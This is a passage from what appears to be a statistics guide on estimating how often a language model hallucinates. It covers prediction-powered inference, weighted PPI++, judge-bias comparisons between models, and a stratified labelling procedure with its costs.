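There is a way to use the same labels without estimating the catch and false-alarm rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the detector's reported rate on a large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on a small labelled one:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(x) − (1/n) × Σ (f(x) − y)

The first sum covers the N unlabelled claims and the second the n labelled ones. The detector's verdict f(x) is 1 if it flags claim x and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if people judged the claim to be hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The 95% interval is

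estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

If a model hallucinates in 10% of its claims, detector C, which catches 90% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, flags 13.5% of 10,000 unlabelled claims. People label another 200 claims at random and find that 20, or 10%, are hallucinated. The detector flags 18 of those and 9 of the 180 correct claims, or 13.5% of the sample, so it overstates the hallucination rate by 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 13.5% flagged in the unlabelled claims gives an estimate of 10%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 4.2 points.

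With a poor detector, though, the interval can be wider than the one from labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flagged share of unlabelled claims − flagged share of labelled claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The value of λ that gives the narrowest interval depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and the method estimates it from the data. The table compares the margins of error for detectors A and C, assuming 200 random labels, 10,000 other claims and a true rate of 10%.

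| Method | Detector A (catches 90%, flags 40% of correct claims) | Detector C (catches 90%, flags 5% of correct claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Correction formula | ±13.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.0 points | ±3.3 points |
| The same, with the best λ | ±4.0 points | ±2.8 points |

With detector C, 200 labels are worth about 440. With detector A, the weight falls to 0.18, and its verdicts add almost nothing.

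This ranking of the methods holds beyond these numbers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels no other method of this general kind improves on the version with the best λ. The proof assumes that the labelled claims are a random sample of the claims under study.

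If they aren't, the formula has an advantage, as Lee and colleagues point out. Suppose the 200 labels come from an older model that hallucinates in 30% of its claims. Detector C would flag 30.5% of that model's claims, so it would look almost unbiased, and prediction-powered inference would estimate the new model's rate at 13% instead of 10%. The formula would still give 10% if the detector's catch and false-alarm rates are the same for both models.

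Fiedler tested that condition on Gemma 3's and Qwen2.5's answers to exam questions. On biology, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same judge error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
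| Formula, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same judge error rates for the models made a small lead appear to be a huge and certain deficit. Estimating separate rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only weighted prediction-powered inference got the direction right, and even its interval missed the true value. On mathematics, where the judge was better and the models almost tied, the shared correction again produced a significant difference that didn't exist. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

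### A procedure for measuring one model

These results suggest a way to estimate how often a model hallucinates on a particular kind of text. Suppose the model has written 10,000 claims. The first step is to score them with two different kinds of method, such as a reference checker and a consistency test, preferably with a different model making the final decisions for each. The two verdicts on each claim divide the claims into four groups.

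People then label a random sample of 200 from all 10,000 claims. They also label 100 extra claims on which the detectors disagree, 50 chosen at random from each of the two groups. These are worth extra attention because errors are common there and the detectors can't settle them. The annotators should look for their own evidence without seeing the detectors' verdicts, and a second person should label some of the claims to measure agreement. The results might look like this:

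| Verdicts | All claims | Labelled | Hallucinated among labelled | Estimated hallucinated in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 500 | 10 | 8 | 400 |
| Only the reference checker flags | 1,000 | 70 | 28 | 400 |
| Only the consistency test flags | 1,000 | 70 | 14 | 200 |
| Neither flags | 7,500 | 150 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 53 | 1,150 |

The raw share of hallucinated claims among the labels is 53 out of 300, or 17.7%, which is too high because the sample contains so many disputed claims. Each group has to count according to its size among all the claims:

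estimate = Σ Wₖ × pₖ

variance = Σ Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

where Wₖ is the group's share of all claims, pₖ the hallucinated share of its labelled claims, and nₖ the number of those. The estimate is 11.5%, with a margin of about 2.6 points. A purely random sample of 300 would have had a margin of 3.6 points.

The same labels show how well the detectors did. The reference checker caught about 800 of the estimated 1,150 hallucinated claims (70%) and flagged 8% of the correct ones. The consistency test caught 52% of the hallucinated claims and flagged 10% of the correct ones. These rates belong in the write-up next to the estimate, each with its own interval.

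Labelling only the disagreements and trusting the detectors when they agree would save money, but it would leave out the largest source of uncertainty here, the claims that neither detector flags. This group contains three quarters of all the claims, and the three errors found among 150 labels are compatible with anything from about 30 to 430 errors in the whole group. Even if the annotators had found none, up to 2% of the group, or 150 claims, could still be hallucinated. Both detectors miss these errors, perhaps because the model repeats them in every sample and the reference checker's search returned a misleading page, so finding them requires labelling claims from this group.

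The simple formula for the margin of error works poorly for groups with very few errors, where an exact binomial interval is safer. It also assumes that claims are independent, but one mistake in a biography often leads to others. A bootstrap accounts for this dependence by resampling whole responses, with all their claims, and recalculating the estimate each time. To compare two models, people need to label claims from both, and the bootstrap should keep the two models' answers to each prompt together.

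The cost of labelling a small sample is modest for ordinary subjects. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for a biography with 26 to 41 claims, or 10 to 15 cents a claim, so 300 claims would cost $30 to $45. Claims scattered across many responses cost more, because the annotator has to research a new subject for nearly every one. At five minutes a claim and $20 an hour, 300 claims would cost $500, and a second annotator for all of them would double that. Specialists in law or medicine charge more. Labelling everything is far more expensive, and Min and colleagues estimated that checking their 6,500 unlabelled biographies by hand would cost $26,000. The cost of a sample recurs, though, because a new model can make different mistakes and needs new labels.
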